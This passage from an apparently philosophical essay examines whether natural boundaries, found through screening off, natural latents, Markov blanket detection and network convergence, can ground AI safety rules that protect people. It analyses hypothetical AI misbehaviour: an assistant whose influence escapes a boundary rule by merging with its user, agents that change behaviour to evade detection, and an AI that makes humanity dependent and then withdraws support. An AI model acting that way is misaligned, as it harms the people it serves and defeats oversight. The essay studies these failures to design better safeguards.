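Their main example is the tobacco mosaic virus, a rod about 300 nanometres long in which 2,130 identical protein units surround a strand of RNA. The virus makes tobacco leaves mottle. The arrangement of its molecules matters, because the same parts put together wrongly would do nothing. Suppose 30 percent of the leaves in a field mottle, but 90 percent of those with an active virus do. If we learn the exact arrangement of the molecules in a leaf's virus, and it is one that works, our estimate of the chance that the leaf mottles rises from 30 to 90 percent. But if we already knew the virus was active, learning the arrangement would leave our estimate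 at about 90 percent.

The dependency is novel because it differs in type from the dependencies among the parts. Amino acids can't mottle a leaf by themselves, and the leaf contains amino acids too, so the division into virus and leaf cuts across the division into kinds of molecule. Franklin and Robertson think biochemists can probably explain what the virus does from its parts, but that it still belongs in our account of the world.

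Two other cases show why the test needs both conditions. When two stars orbit each other, we can calculate the pair's path around a black hole from their joint centre of mass, without following each star. The pair therefore screens off the details, but it isn't novel, because it obeys the same law of gravity as the individual stars. Total cholesterol doesn't screen off the details, because its effect on heart disease depends on how much of it is high-density and how much is low-density.

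A trout-turkey consists of one particular trout and one particular turkey. To predict where it will go, we have to predict where each animal will go and combine the results. Nothing about the whole makes these details irrelevant, so trout-turkeys fail the test. McAllister might answer that this only expresses a preference for things that save us work. But whether the details still matter depends on probabilities, which are the same whatever we prefer.

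That person does have to use the same variables. Franklin and Robertson consider a creature that treats "trout-turkey" as a basic variable, but they set aside the questions of why "trout" is a better variable and why "green" is better than "grue".

### The recoded bit

This omission matters for W, the recoded state of the gene (W = E xor V, where E is the toxin and V the gene). Suppose the gene makes a protein whenever it is active, and let X be 1 when the protein is present, so that X always equals V. V screens off the toxin, because once we know V, the toxin is irrelevant to whether the protein is present. W does not screen off the toxin, because if we know only that W is 1, the probability that the protein is present is one half, and learning whether the toxin is present then lets us work out whether the protein is.

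But anyone who recodes the gene can recode the protein too. Let Y = E xor X. Y always equals W, so once we know W, the toxin is irrelevant to Y. If we know only that V is 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.9, and learning about the toxin again lets us determine Y. Screening off therefore favours V only if X is a better thing to explain than Y.

We can compare what the main positions imply about W and about an object made of Anna's hand and Ben's hat, where Anna and Ben are strangers.

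| Test | Does W pass in the original cell? | Do the hand and the hat pass as one thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive naturalness (Lewis) | Poorly, if its shortest physical definition is longer than V's | Poorly, because the definition has to specify a hand and a hat separately |
| Causal mechanism (Boyd) | No: adding toxin flips W, and nothing in the cell restores it | No: nothing keeps the two together |
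| Entrenchment (Goodman) | No, because we have no record of using it | No, for the same reason |
| Projectibility without redundancy (Ladyman and Ross) | No, if predicting W takes more computation than predicting V | No: we can predict everything by following each separately |
| Screening off and novelty | Only if we also recode its effects | No, for the same reason as a trout-turkey |

McAllister would admit both. Everyone else can exclude the hand and the hat. Lewis observes that matter changes abruptly at the edge of a cat, which counts against this object only because there is no such change at the wrist, between Anna's hand and her arm. The whole of Anna combined with Ben's hat would have sharp edges everywhere, so Lewis would have to exclude it by the length of its definition.

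W is harder to rule out. Entrenchment excludes it only for people with our history. Ladyman and Ross can appeal to physically possible devices, such as a probe inside the membrane that reads V without any information about the toxin. McAllister disallows this appeal to physics, but it is a good answer if we don't accept his restriction. Boyd's test has the further advantage that its results differ between cells. If the gene responds to the toxin, as it did in the altered cell, the response keeps W at 0 nine times out of ten, so a mechanism supports W.

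### Ranking boundaries

All these tests except McAllister's allow for degrees, or could be made to. Petersen's *Composition as pattern* (2018) develops a test that explicitly allows for them. On his view, some things make up a further thing if together they form a compressible pattern and each part helps to compress the rest. A table and a person called Robin don't make up a "table-Robin", because a description of one doesn't shorten the description of the other. A neat pyramid of blocks scores higher than a jumbled pile, though both may pass.

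Petersen considers only connected regions at a single moment, so the test doesn't yet apply to Anna's hand and Ben's hat unless they touch, in which case it would presumably exclude them. But it gives awkward results for similar things. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen pushed two quarters together on a table and asked whether he had made a new thing, and Petersen accepts that he had. Two people shaking hands would apparently make a new thing too, since their bodies are so similar that describing one shortens the description of the other. A test based on compression favors similar parts, but what matters for an agent is how its parts work together, so a ranking of agent boundaries would need to include facts about causes.

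Scores also depend on the computer used for compression. Any finite set of data compresses to one bit on a machine with those data built into it. Petersen is tempted to reply that a small, simple machine is more natural, which brings back Lewis's answer. For standard machines, though, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most some constant c, the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other. If one pattern saves over 2c bits more than another on the first machine, it also saves more on the second. For example, if c is 10,000 bits and one pattern saves a million bits on the first machine while another saves a hundred, the first pattern will rank higher on both machines, even though the exact scores differ.

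Large differences therefore remain when the machine changes, but compression can't rank V above W. Recording the toxin and the gene takes about 0.94 bits per cell on average, and so does recording the toxin and W, because each record determines the other. More data wouldn't change this. To prefer V, a system would have to consider what happens when someone adds toxin.

To protect people, an AI needs their boundaries to rank well above the alternatives it might confuse with them, but it may not need a line between real and unreal boundaries. The hand and the hat rank near the bottom on every test in the table, so designers can exclude them without settling which test is correct. To exclude variables like W, designers would need to include facts about interventions. The closest scores would be between good candidates, such as a patient's body with and without the pacemaker. A small change in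 the measure could reverse their order, but a system that detected how close the scores were could protect both.

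## Whether different observers would find the same boundaries

A ranking of boundaries protects people only if the AI using it ranks them roughly as we do. Realists generally expect any mind that studies the world carefully to do so, while conventionalists don't. A theorem now gives conditions under which one mind's concepts must be recoverable from another's, and some experimental evidence bears on whether algorithms and neural networks converge in practice.

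### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe. They may still explain their observations with quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

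The answer depends on two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they share.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The main theorem is that any latent mediating between the observables determines any latent redundant across them. The value of a redundant latent is part of what X₁ and X₂ share, and the mediator captures everything they share. So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, his determines hers. If both are natural, each determines the other, and the two differ only in how their values are labeled.

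Alice can't get this guarantee with weaker conditions. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice can be sure of recovering her latent from whichever one he chooses only if her latent is redundant.

The premises are substantial. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, they must make the same predictions about both, and Bob's latent must explain all the dependence between them. The problem of variable choice returns in a milder form, because each agent can describe X₁ in any vocabulary but they must agree on where X₁ stops and X₂ starts.

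### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a box contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80 percent of the time and one that does so 20 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 1,000. X₁ is the first batch, X₂ is the second, and Λ is the kind of coin.

Once we know the kind of coin, the first batch gives no further information about the second, so mediation holds exactly. A batch with h heads and t tails favours the first kind of coin by odds of 4^(h − t) to 1. Ten flips with eight heads give odds of 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1, and 1,000 flips leave practically no doubt. We can therefore infer the kind of coin from either batch alone, so Λ is redundant too.

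Bob might think about the second batch in terms of the complete list of results from the first, or in terms of the kind of coin together with the day's weather. We can work out the kind of coin from either.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a less tidy case, in which the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. They consider which side came up more often in a batch. If we know one batch, our remaining uncertainty about which side won the other averages 0.058 bits, mostly because some coins are nearly fair. The winning side is therefore almost redundant. For approximate cases like this, the theorem says that

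H(R | M) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂,

where R is the redundant latent, M is the mediator, ε₁ is the error in mediation and ε₂ is the error in redundancy. The exact bias mediates perfectly, so it determines the winning side to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

However, neither variable is a natural latent. If we know only that heads won, the batches still share about 2.9 bits of information, because a first batch with 95 percent heads makes a similar second batch much more likely. The exact bias accounts for all of this shared information, but 1,000 flips reveal the bias only to within about 0.03. Rounding the bias would be a compromise that satisfies each condition with some error.

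### Is a membrane's location a natural latent?

A Markov blanket guarantees only mediation. If X₁ is the inside of a cell and X₂ is the outside, the membrane's state may account for everything they share. But we usually can't work out that state from either side alone. For example, a receptor may have registered a toxin that has since washed away, leaving no trace in the fluid outside. Another observer could explain the same dependence by the complete state of the inside, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the membrane's state can be recovered from that.

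The membrane's location is approximately redundant if we choose different observables. Let X₁ be a detailed snapshot of the cell and its surroundings, and let X₂ be another taken a second later. The concentrations of many chemicals change abruptly at the membrane, so either snapshot is enough to locate it. The location doesn't mediate between the snapshots, since they have much else in common, such as which genes are active. But only Bob's latent has to mediate for the location to be recoverable from it. If his latent explains everything that the two snapshots share, it determines where the membrane is, however strange his concepts are.

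This result supports realism but doesn't establish it. Anything we can compute from redundant latents is also redundant, so the guarantee applies equally to the membrane and to a line halfway between the membrane and the nucleus. Bob has the information about both lines, but the theorem doesn't imply that he would treat either as a boundary.

Natural latents help us choose between V, the state of the gene, and W, which combines that state with the toxin E. Suppose the gene keeps its state from one moment to the next, while the toxin comes and goes at random and is present 10 percent of the time. V is then a natural latent over the two moments, but W isn't, because even if we know everything about the second moment, we don't know whether the toxin was present at the first. This leaves H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty about the earlier value of W.

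An observer who describes each moment by E and W gets the same result, because the quantity that persists is "E xor W", which is V. The two vocabularies therefore lead to the same natural latent, although they gave different amounts of leakage. But if the toxin also persists, W is as redundant as V, and this method can't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show that V is inside anything.

Much of what people want a boundary to protect fits the redundancy condition poorly. If a woman has told nobody about a plan, we can't recover it from what she says, even if it explains what she later does, so the plan isn't redundant across her words and actions. We can locate her skin from many separate observations, but the theorem applies less well to more private things.

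### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

The theorem takes the observables as given, so we still have to ask whether different observers would have the same ones and summarise them the same way. People who work on natural abstractions disagree about this, and their usual example is a gas.

The argument that boundaries depend on the observer starts with pressure, which sorts the possible arrangements of molecules into groups. These groups are useful to us because we are large and care about large-scale effects. An observer who cared only about the position of one molecule would sort the arrangements differently, and could learn almost nothing about that position from the pressure. Whether pressure is a good summary would therefore depend on the observer's purpose.

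The best reply is that collisions amplify tiny differences. After a while, even an observer who cares about one molecule can't predict its position better than the pressure, temperature and volume allow, unless the observer measured the earlier state with extraordinary precision. On this view, what an observer can measure matters much more than its interests.

This reply makes abstractions depend on an observer's senses instead of its goals, so they still depend on the observer. Defenders of convergence add that capable observers extend their senses, as people did when they built infrared cameras. A general-purpose agent also often doesn't know in advance which facts it will need, like a player who learns how to win only near the end of a game. It therefore has reason to learn many abstractions and to pick up new ones quickly, so two such agents should come to track increasingly similar things.

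A critic can respond that a gas is an unusually easy case, because almost any goal leads an observer to the same few variables. A richer world has a huge number of sound abstractions at many scales, and an agent with limited time learns the ones that serve its goals. The agent may not be able to learn an unfamiliar concept quickly if it depends on many others.

The critic's point seems stronger for people's boundaries than for pressure. An AI that works among people has to predict them, so it has a reason to track where their bodies are. It has less reason to distinguish a patient with a pacemaker from one who carries a phone, unless its goals or training make that difference matter. So how far observers would agree on these boundaries is partly an empirical question.

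### Algorithms that look for boundaries

One way to investigate this is to give an algorithm unlabelled data and see which boundaries it finds. The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* labels each small element of a system, at each moment, as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. Elements can change labels, so the algorithm can follow things that move or exchange matter, but an element can't pass directly from the object to the environment.

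The researchers tried the algorithm on four simulations, including Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that strikes one end makes a ball swing out at the other. The algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the nearly still ones as the environment, with a boundary that existed only briefly around each collision. Its next most common solution made the still balls the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. The same algorithm therefore found two different boundaries, both reasonable, in the same kind of data.

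For a burning fuse, the data were temperature, fuel and oxidiser levels at 200 places and 800 moments, for 200 simulated flames. The algorithm usually identified the flame as the object, with a boundary at the front and back of the burning zone. Sometimes it identified the burnt part of the fuse instead, but these solutions scored worse on the statistical measure the researchers used to compare runs.

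In the simulation closest to biology, a soup of particles gathered into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The algorithm found five objects: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane that replaced it, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It therefore treated the membrane as two successive objects rather than as the boundary of one cell.

The researchers chose beforehand which quantities to record, assumed that the underlying dynamics were linear, and set how many dimensions each object could have. For the cell, they allowed for 11 objects and set up the model to favour objects that occupy one region of space. They also concede that the theory of Markov blankets can't select one blanket from the many in a system, so they add a preference for simple descriptions. They claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that the resulting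 labels have metaphysical significance.

These experiments concern objects in general, but Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, looks specifically for agents. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Gunnar Zarncke*, the project could give regulators tools to detect agents without relying on designers' descriptions of their systems.

Zarncke's program takes a table of unlabelled measurements over time and discards variables that hardly change. It groups the rest by how much information they share, then tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket. If the test fails, the program regroups them into fewer groups and tests again. Finally, it sorts the variables in each group into inputs, outputs and internal states. Zarncke tested the program on simulated agents that shared an environment. Each agent was a simple controller with a few states.

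Zarncke describes the program's successes without giving accuracy figures, and its failures are more informative. When agents interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one. It also merged agents that did exactly the same thing, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight. It misclassified variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke altered the simulated agents to avoid such variables. The method can't yet find agents in real data, and Zarncke warns that overlooking a common cause could put a boundary in the wrong place.

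Merging people into one agent would be a serious fault in a system meant to protect them. A married couple share a home, money and conversation, so a program like this might count them as one agent. A rule against crossing that agent's boundary would then not protect either of them from the other.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

We have much more evidence on whether neural networks come to represent things in similar ways. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and researchers can compare which inputs two networks represent as similar. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the *platonic representation hypothesis*.

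In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two flaws in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. Wider networks, which use longer lists of numbers, can look similar by chance. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to score higher even when the networks are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which text went with which image, remeasuring similarity many times, and counting only how far the true score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones.

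Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A more local measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its ten nearest in the other. Unrelated networks would share about 1 percent of these neighbours. The correlation of this measure with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. They conclude that networks are increasingly alike in which items are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

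In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison mixes up the difference between local and global structure with the difference between links and distances. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, then counted how many of those links each pair of networks shared. All 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

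They then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the two networks. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained as they made this requirement stricter.

| Strictness | Weight of a link if its lengths differ by 10 percent | Agreement left, nearest neighbours | Agreement left, global links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Moderate | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
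| Strict | under 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline was inevitable, since the stricter rules give less weight to any mismatch. More importantly, the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

This is only moderately encouraging for agent boundaries. To decide where a person ends, a system has to draw a line somewhere in a range of cases that runs from a tooth filling through a pacemaker to a phone. Two systems that agree about which cases are most alike might still draw the line in different places. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports no consensus about what the networks are converging on, and notes that similarity depends on the data used in the comparison as well as on the models.

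Most of these networks only describe inputs, but telling V from W may require predicting what happens when someone acts. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict the results of actions in five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope. The networks used the same kind of predictor, but each received images through a different pretrained vision model. In most of the tasks, the predictors that used transformer-based vision models came to represent situations in more similar ways during training. A predictor that used ResNet, an older design, did not clearly converge with the others.

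Li and colleagues attribute this gap to architecture. But the ResNet version also performed worst in four of the five tasks. In the block-pushing task, it succeeded 26 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the reference model. Its poor performance could explain part of the gap. If architecture explains most of it, though, that is a reason to doubt that very different minds would agree, since two designs for processing images are much more alike than a human brain and an AI.

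Even networks with similar representations may use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), though mathematics was an exception.

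These figures need some caution, because Usama and Chang used the overall measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in wide networks. Usama and Chang's untrained networks were more alike (0.864) than their trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity comes from design rather than learning. They also tested whether the models used the information they shared. A simple detector trained on one model was right 66 percent of the time when it predicted whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the detector relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the answers, which suggests that the models made little use of it. Two AI systems might likewise both represent where a person ends while only one of them uses that information when it acts.

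None of these network studies tests whether the models recognise agents or their boundaries. The networks also learned mostly from photographs and text that people produced, so their agreement is weak evidence about a mind that learned from something else. Zarncke's experiment is the only one described here that is about agents, and it is the least developed.

### When the model changes, or the world does

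An AI that agrees with us now may stop agreeing as it learns more, which is the problem of stability. Peter de Blanc described a version of this problem in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis. When an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one, a goal that refers to things in the old model may no longer be well defined. An AI told to respect the boundaries of persons would face this problem if its new model described only molecules.

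Natural latents offer a partial solution. Suppose the old model correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the latents of the new model explain everything those parts share. Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent in the old model is then a function of the new model's latents. They suggest this could explain how scientific concepts survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. An AI that switched to modeling the world as molecules could therefore still work out where a person's skin is. But something would have to rewrite its instructions in the new terms. The result also doesn't apply where the old model's predictions were wrong, and wrong predictions are a common reason for replacing a model.

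The AI's own actions cause a different problem, because they can change the facts it uses to find a boundary. Suppose someone swaps the coin for one of the other kind with probability 0.1 between the two batches of flips. The second batch, which identified the first coin almost perfectly when there were no swaps, now leaves H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty about it. If the probability of a swap is one half, the second batch gives no information about the first coin. Even if Alice and Bob agreed about everything while nobody touched the coin, they may make different predictions once someone starts swapping it.

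Zarncke's merged agents suggest a more troubling case, in which a person comes to rely on an AI assistant and exchanges messages with it all day. A program that groups variables by the information they share might eventually count the two as a single agent. The assistant's influence on the person would then take place inside a boundary instead of crossing one, so the rule would restrict the assistant less as its influence grew. Zarncke also notes that an agent might change its behaviour in response to the attempt to detect it, and that the change might appear only after the recording ends.

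Designers could have the AI read people's boundaries from records made before it began to act. But the records would go out of date as people grew, became pregnant or chose to have implants. To update them safely, the designers would need a way to distinguish these changes from ones the AI had caused to get around the rule.

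## Whether a natural boundary gives a reason to respect it

An AI could find the same boundaries that we do, keep track of them as it learned, and still do nothing to protect them. If a boundary is natural, does that give anyone a reason to leave it alone? Philosophers have mostly discussed the narrower question of why we should use natural terms to think about and describe the world.

### Dasgupta's challenge

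Shamik Dasgupta pressed this question in *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018), calling it the "problem of missing value". Realists such as Sider hold that we do better to think in terms of green than of grue, whatever we prefer. Dasgupta asks what could explain this.

Calling a boundary "natural" can't explain why we should respect it. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, recounts how Dasgupta borrows Lewis's remark that the name "Armstrong" doesn't give anyone mighty biceps. Realists have to show that what they call naturalness deserves to guide us.

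Realists might answer that natural properties match the world's structure. In response, Dasgupta introduces "gratural" properties, which stand to natural ones as grue stands to green. If realists may posit a natural structure and tell us to match it, someone else may posit a gratural structure and tell us to match that. Realists could add that naturalness is itself natural and graturalness is not, but that helps only if naturalness already matters, which is what they were supposed to explain. According to Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, Dasgupta also rejects answers based on laws, causation and induction. If laws are simple generalisations in natural terms, for example, we can ask why scientists should look for those rather than for simple generalisations in gratural terms.

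Dasgupta concludes that our own preferences make some properties better to think with. He suggests a return to a view like Goodman's, on which the world is a "structureless mess" that we sort into categories. But his argument by itself shows only that nobody has to care about natural properties, and it leaves open whether any exist.

### Three ways to answer

Sider discusses the reply that it is simply part of what "should" means that scientists should aim for laws. The reply is inspired by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, though he might not put it so bluntly. Dasgupta can respond that another community might use the word for a different relation, "shmould", and that scientists shmould aim for the gratural generalisations. The answer to Dasgupta is that this changes the subject, because the question was what scientists should do.

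Sider thinks every realist has to say this eventually, but that it comes too early here. P. F. Strawson similarly held that relying on induction is part of what we mean by "reasonable". Suppose some people became more certain, with each black raven they saw, that the next one wouldn't be black. They could say that this is what *they* mean by "reasonable", and our standard would then seem to rest on an arbitrary choice of meaning.

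Sider answers with an account of when such a choice makes a claim less than objective. Whether an "appletini" is a martini isn't an objective matter, because we could have used "martini" more strictly for the same purpose, and the two meanings are equally natural. Suppose, however, that Mars contains exactly one atom of lithium, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. If "lithium" meant lithium-minus, the sentence "there is lithium on Mars" would be false. The sentence is still objectively true, because lithium-minus is a far less natural meaning. For Sider, a claim fails to be objective only if some other meaning would change its truth value, would serve the same purpose, and is at least as natural as the actual one. "Shmould" is much less natural than "should", so it doesn't make claims about what we should do less objective. This assumes that the correct account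 of "should" refers to natural properties, and Sider only sketches such an account.

The answer uses naturalness to defend the value of naturalness. Sider accepts this because he wants to let realists reasonably resist the argument, and he doesn't expect to convert Dasgupta or anyone undecided. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, has since argued that objectivity itself includes a kind of normativity that no natural fact about the cosmos can supply. If he is right, an account that uses only meanings and naturalness leaves something out.

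Andrews thinks that a purely defensive answer leads to stalemate. He grants that nothing explains why natural properties ought to feature in our theories, but holds that nothing has to, because their value is intrinsic. He then asks Dasgupta, in turn, why we should care which properties we prefer. If the answer is that preferences at least explain a property's value, we can ask why a value needs an explanation. Each side then has a value it can't explain, so the lack of an explanation doesn't count against realism alone.

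This is a fair reply about theories, but the two sides are less alike when it comes to action. A preference already moves the person who has it, so someone who prefers coffee needs no further reason to reach for the cup. But a person can recognise that a property is natural without being moved to do anything.

### From thinking to acting

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) applies the problem to action. Suppose that we ought to do something but ought-twin not to do it, where ought-twin is a relation similar to ought. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide which to act on. If we say that "ought" is the more natural relation, we can still ask why to follow the more natural one. On this argument, the only people who avoid the problem are those who think that asking what I ought to do is the same as asking what to do, so that an answer settles what to do.

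The two-bit cell gives a version of this for an AI. V is the state of the gene, and W combines that state with the toxin outside. Say that a system *respects* the cell if it keeps V independent of the toxin, and *shmespects* it if it keeps W independent of the toxin. A system that respects the original cell can leave it alone, while one that shmespects it will rewire the gene to respond to the toxin. The second system could accept a proof that respect is the more natural relation and still go on rewiring the gene.

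A defensive answer like Sider's is therefore of little use here. People who want to protect human boundaries already believe those boundaries matter. They need an AI that acts accordingly, and an AI with other aims has no position that realists must defend.

Such an AI may still have an ordinary reason to think about boundaries, since they help it predict people. But this isn't a reason to respect those boundaries. Knowing about a boundary can also help someone violate it, as when a poisoner knows what passes through skin.

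### Rocks, bacteria and fences

Ordinary cases also count against the idea that a boundary deserves respect simply because it is natural. A rock has a clearly defined surface, but splitting the rock does not wrong it. Many benign tumours have a fibrous capsule that separates them cleanly from the surrounding tissue. The capsule is no reason to spare the tumour, and mainly makes it easier to remove.

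A bacterium has all four of the properties in the agent cluster, yet doctors prescribe antibiotics without any regret on its behalf. This is a problem even for the narrower view that only natural *agent* boundaries call for respect, which sets aside rocks and tumours as non-agents or poor examples of agents. Perhaps a bacterium's boundary does give us a reason to respect it, which the patient's health easily outweighs, but that reason would have to be very slight. If a course of antibiotics kills a trillion bacteria, and each one counted for even a billionth of a person, the treatment would be as bad as killing a thousand people.

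Naturalness doesn't seem necessary either. Critch's examples of boundaries include a fence around a family's yard and a national border. The fence is a physical thing, but what binds the neighbours is mostly the property line. If a storm blows the fence down, they still may not plant potatoes on the other side, and if the builder put it a metre too far over, the family doesn't gain a metre of land. An army that crosses an unmarked border in a desert has invaded a country. These lines are fiat boundaries, and people are bound by them anyway. (Not by all of them. Some borders are unjust, so the fact that people drew a line isn't sufficient either.)

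A realist might say that we have reason to respect property lines only because they protect people, who have natural boundaries of their own. That is plausible for a family's yard, but the reason comes from the family's interest in living undisturbed. We would have the same reason even if skin turned out not to be a natural boundary.

Naturalness does help us find out which actions there is reason to avoid. If breaches of skin usually injure people, then an AI that knows where someone's skin is can predict many of the actions that will injure them. Those actions are wrong because of the injury, and an AI that is indifferent to injury gains no motive to avoid them from knowing where the skin is.

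### Respect as a norm that emerges

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* proposes that when fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems form, standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to form with them. This is the best answer available to Critch, and it doesn't require boundaries to have intrinsic value. It is part of the same speculation for which he suspects there is a theorem, and it relies on boundaries being easy to agree on.

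Critch's word for such points of agreement, "Schelling", comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station was a better place to meet only because each person expected the other to think of it.

Suppose that two systems could each stop at any of 100 lines and will fight unless they choose the same one. If both choose at random, they agree one time in 100. If one line stands out, so that each chooses it with probability 0.9, they agree at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. The line has to stand out to both systems, but it doesn't have to be natural. Negotiators ran much of the border between the United States and Canada along the 49th parallel, which nothing in the landscape marked. And some natural lines don't stand out. Farmers dividing a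 field can't use the natural boundary between two layers of rock deep underground, because they can't see it. Critch's argument therefore depends on whether a boundary is salient rather than whether it is natural. Natural boundaries are often salient, and an AI that learned from human writing would find many of our conventional ones salient too.

A norm requires both an agreed line and a reason for each party to respect it. Suppose cooperation brings a system 1 unit of benefit per round and has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. The system's expected total benefit is then 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. If seizing what lies across the line ends the cooperation, the system does better by respecting the line only when the seizure would bring it less than 10 units. For a system that gains a hundredth as much from cooperating, the threshold falls to 0.1 units.

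Dasgupta could accept this explanation, since it rests on what the parties want. It also stops applying when they no longer need each other. Predators and parasites have lived by breaking into other organisms for a very long time, and no norm has emerged to stop them. They don't refute Critch, who has in mind interactions that benefit both sides. But a theorem would need a premise about dependence or power, and we most want to know whether that premise would hold between people and a very capable AI.

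### When a crossing is not a violation

A norm against crossing any boundary would make life impossible, since living things eat, mate and talk. In Critch's example of two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, Alex's DNA doesn't violate Bailey's boundary as long as Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up.

The measure of infiltration is the same for an invited exchange as for a forced one. Suppose Alex's DNA is equally likely to be any of four variants, and Bailey can't tell which before it arrives. Once there is an opening in Bailey's membrane, log₂ 4 = 2 bits get in, whether Bailey made the opening or Alex tore it. The cases differ one step earlier, in whether Bailey's rule led to the opening. An AI that only kept infiltration low would therefore prevent both the invited exchange and the forced one.

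Following one's own decision rule falls well short of consent. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is following its own rule, and so is a man who sends his savings to a swindler. For consent, the Belmont Report, which Critch admires, requires research subjects to have the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Critch seems to want something similar when he discusses whether people will be able to correct an AI. In a passage from Part 3b, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he writes that the AI must not interfere with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that "diminishes the human's autonomy". That would rule out many lies. But an ordinary conversation also changes what someone perceives and thinks, so the restriction depends on what counts as diminishing autonomy, and the formulas don't define autonomy.

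### Surgery, dependence and cancer

A commenter on the compilation gives surgery as a case where it is right to intrude on someone's boundary. A reply, apparently by Lakin, is that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, though consent doesn't always cancel a violation. That doesn't cover accident victims who arrive unconscious, whom surgeons operate on because they assume the patient would agree. An AI could reason the same way, but if it may act on predicted consent, its own predictions can justify crossing any boundary. Hospitals limit this by waiting until the patient wakes up whenever they can, but that is a medical rule and doesn't follow from the definition of a boundary.

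The same commenter describes an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run their civilisation without it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, though the AI never touches them. The reply treats this as theft if the AI had promised its support, because a promise gives the other party something to plan around. That seems right, but it doesn't cover the case where the AI promised nothing.

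Critch's definition can do somewhat better. He calls an environment a living system's niche if it leaves the system's decision rule intact, as his survival condition requires. Switching off the machines destroys humanity's niche. However, the condition doesn't distinguish an AI that caused the dependence from a bystander who fails to send food to a famine. To blame the AI more than the bystander, we have to compare what happened with how people, who could feed themselves before the AI came, would have fared without it.

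The rule also forbids too little in the case of cancer. As Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin report, Dalrymple's plan would probably not prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the Markov blanket. Their further reason, that intervening there would conflict with preserving the boundary, is weaker, because a patient who asks for treatment opens the boundary, as Bailey does. The rule therefore needn't stop an AI from helping, though it doesn't require the AI to help.

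With cancer, the line between inside and outside isn't very clear. Tobacco smoke, sunlight and some viruses cause cancer by crossing the body's surface. At the scale of tissues, an invasive tumour clearly violates a boundary, since its cells break through the membrane that separates one layer of tissue from the next.

### Cell, person and community

If boundaries exist at several scales, protecting one can mean breaching another. Very little has been written about this in connection with AI safety. The commenter who raised surgery also mentions conflicts between levels, and doubts that any single rule could resolve them. The table gives three such conflicts.

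| Situation | What protects the smaller boundary | What protects the larger boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A patient needs chemotherapy | Sparing the patient's dividing cells | Killing many of them |
| A member wants to leave a closed community | Letting the member go | Keeping the community together |
| Sacrificing some people would make humanity's survival more likely | Sparing those people | Sacrificing them |

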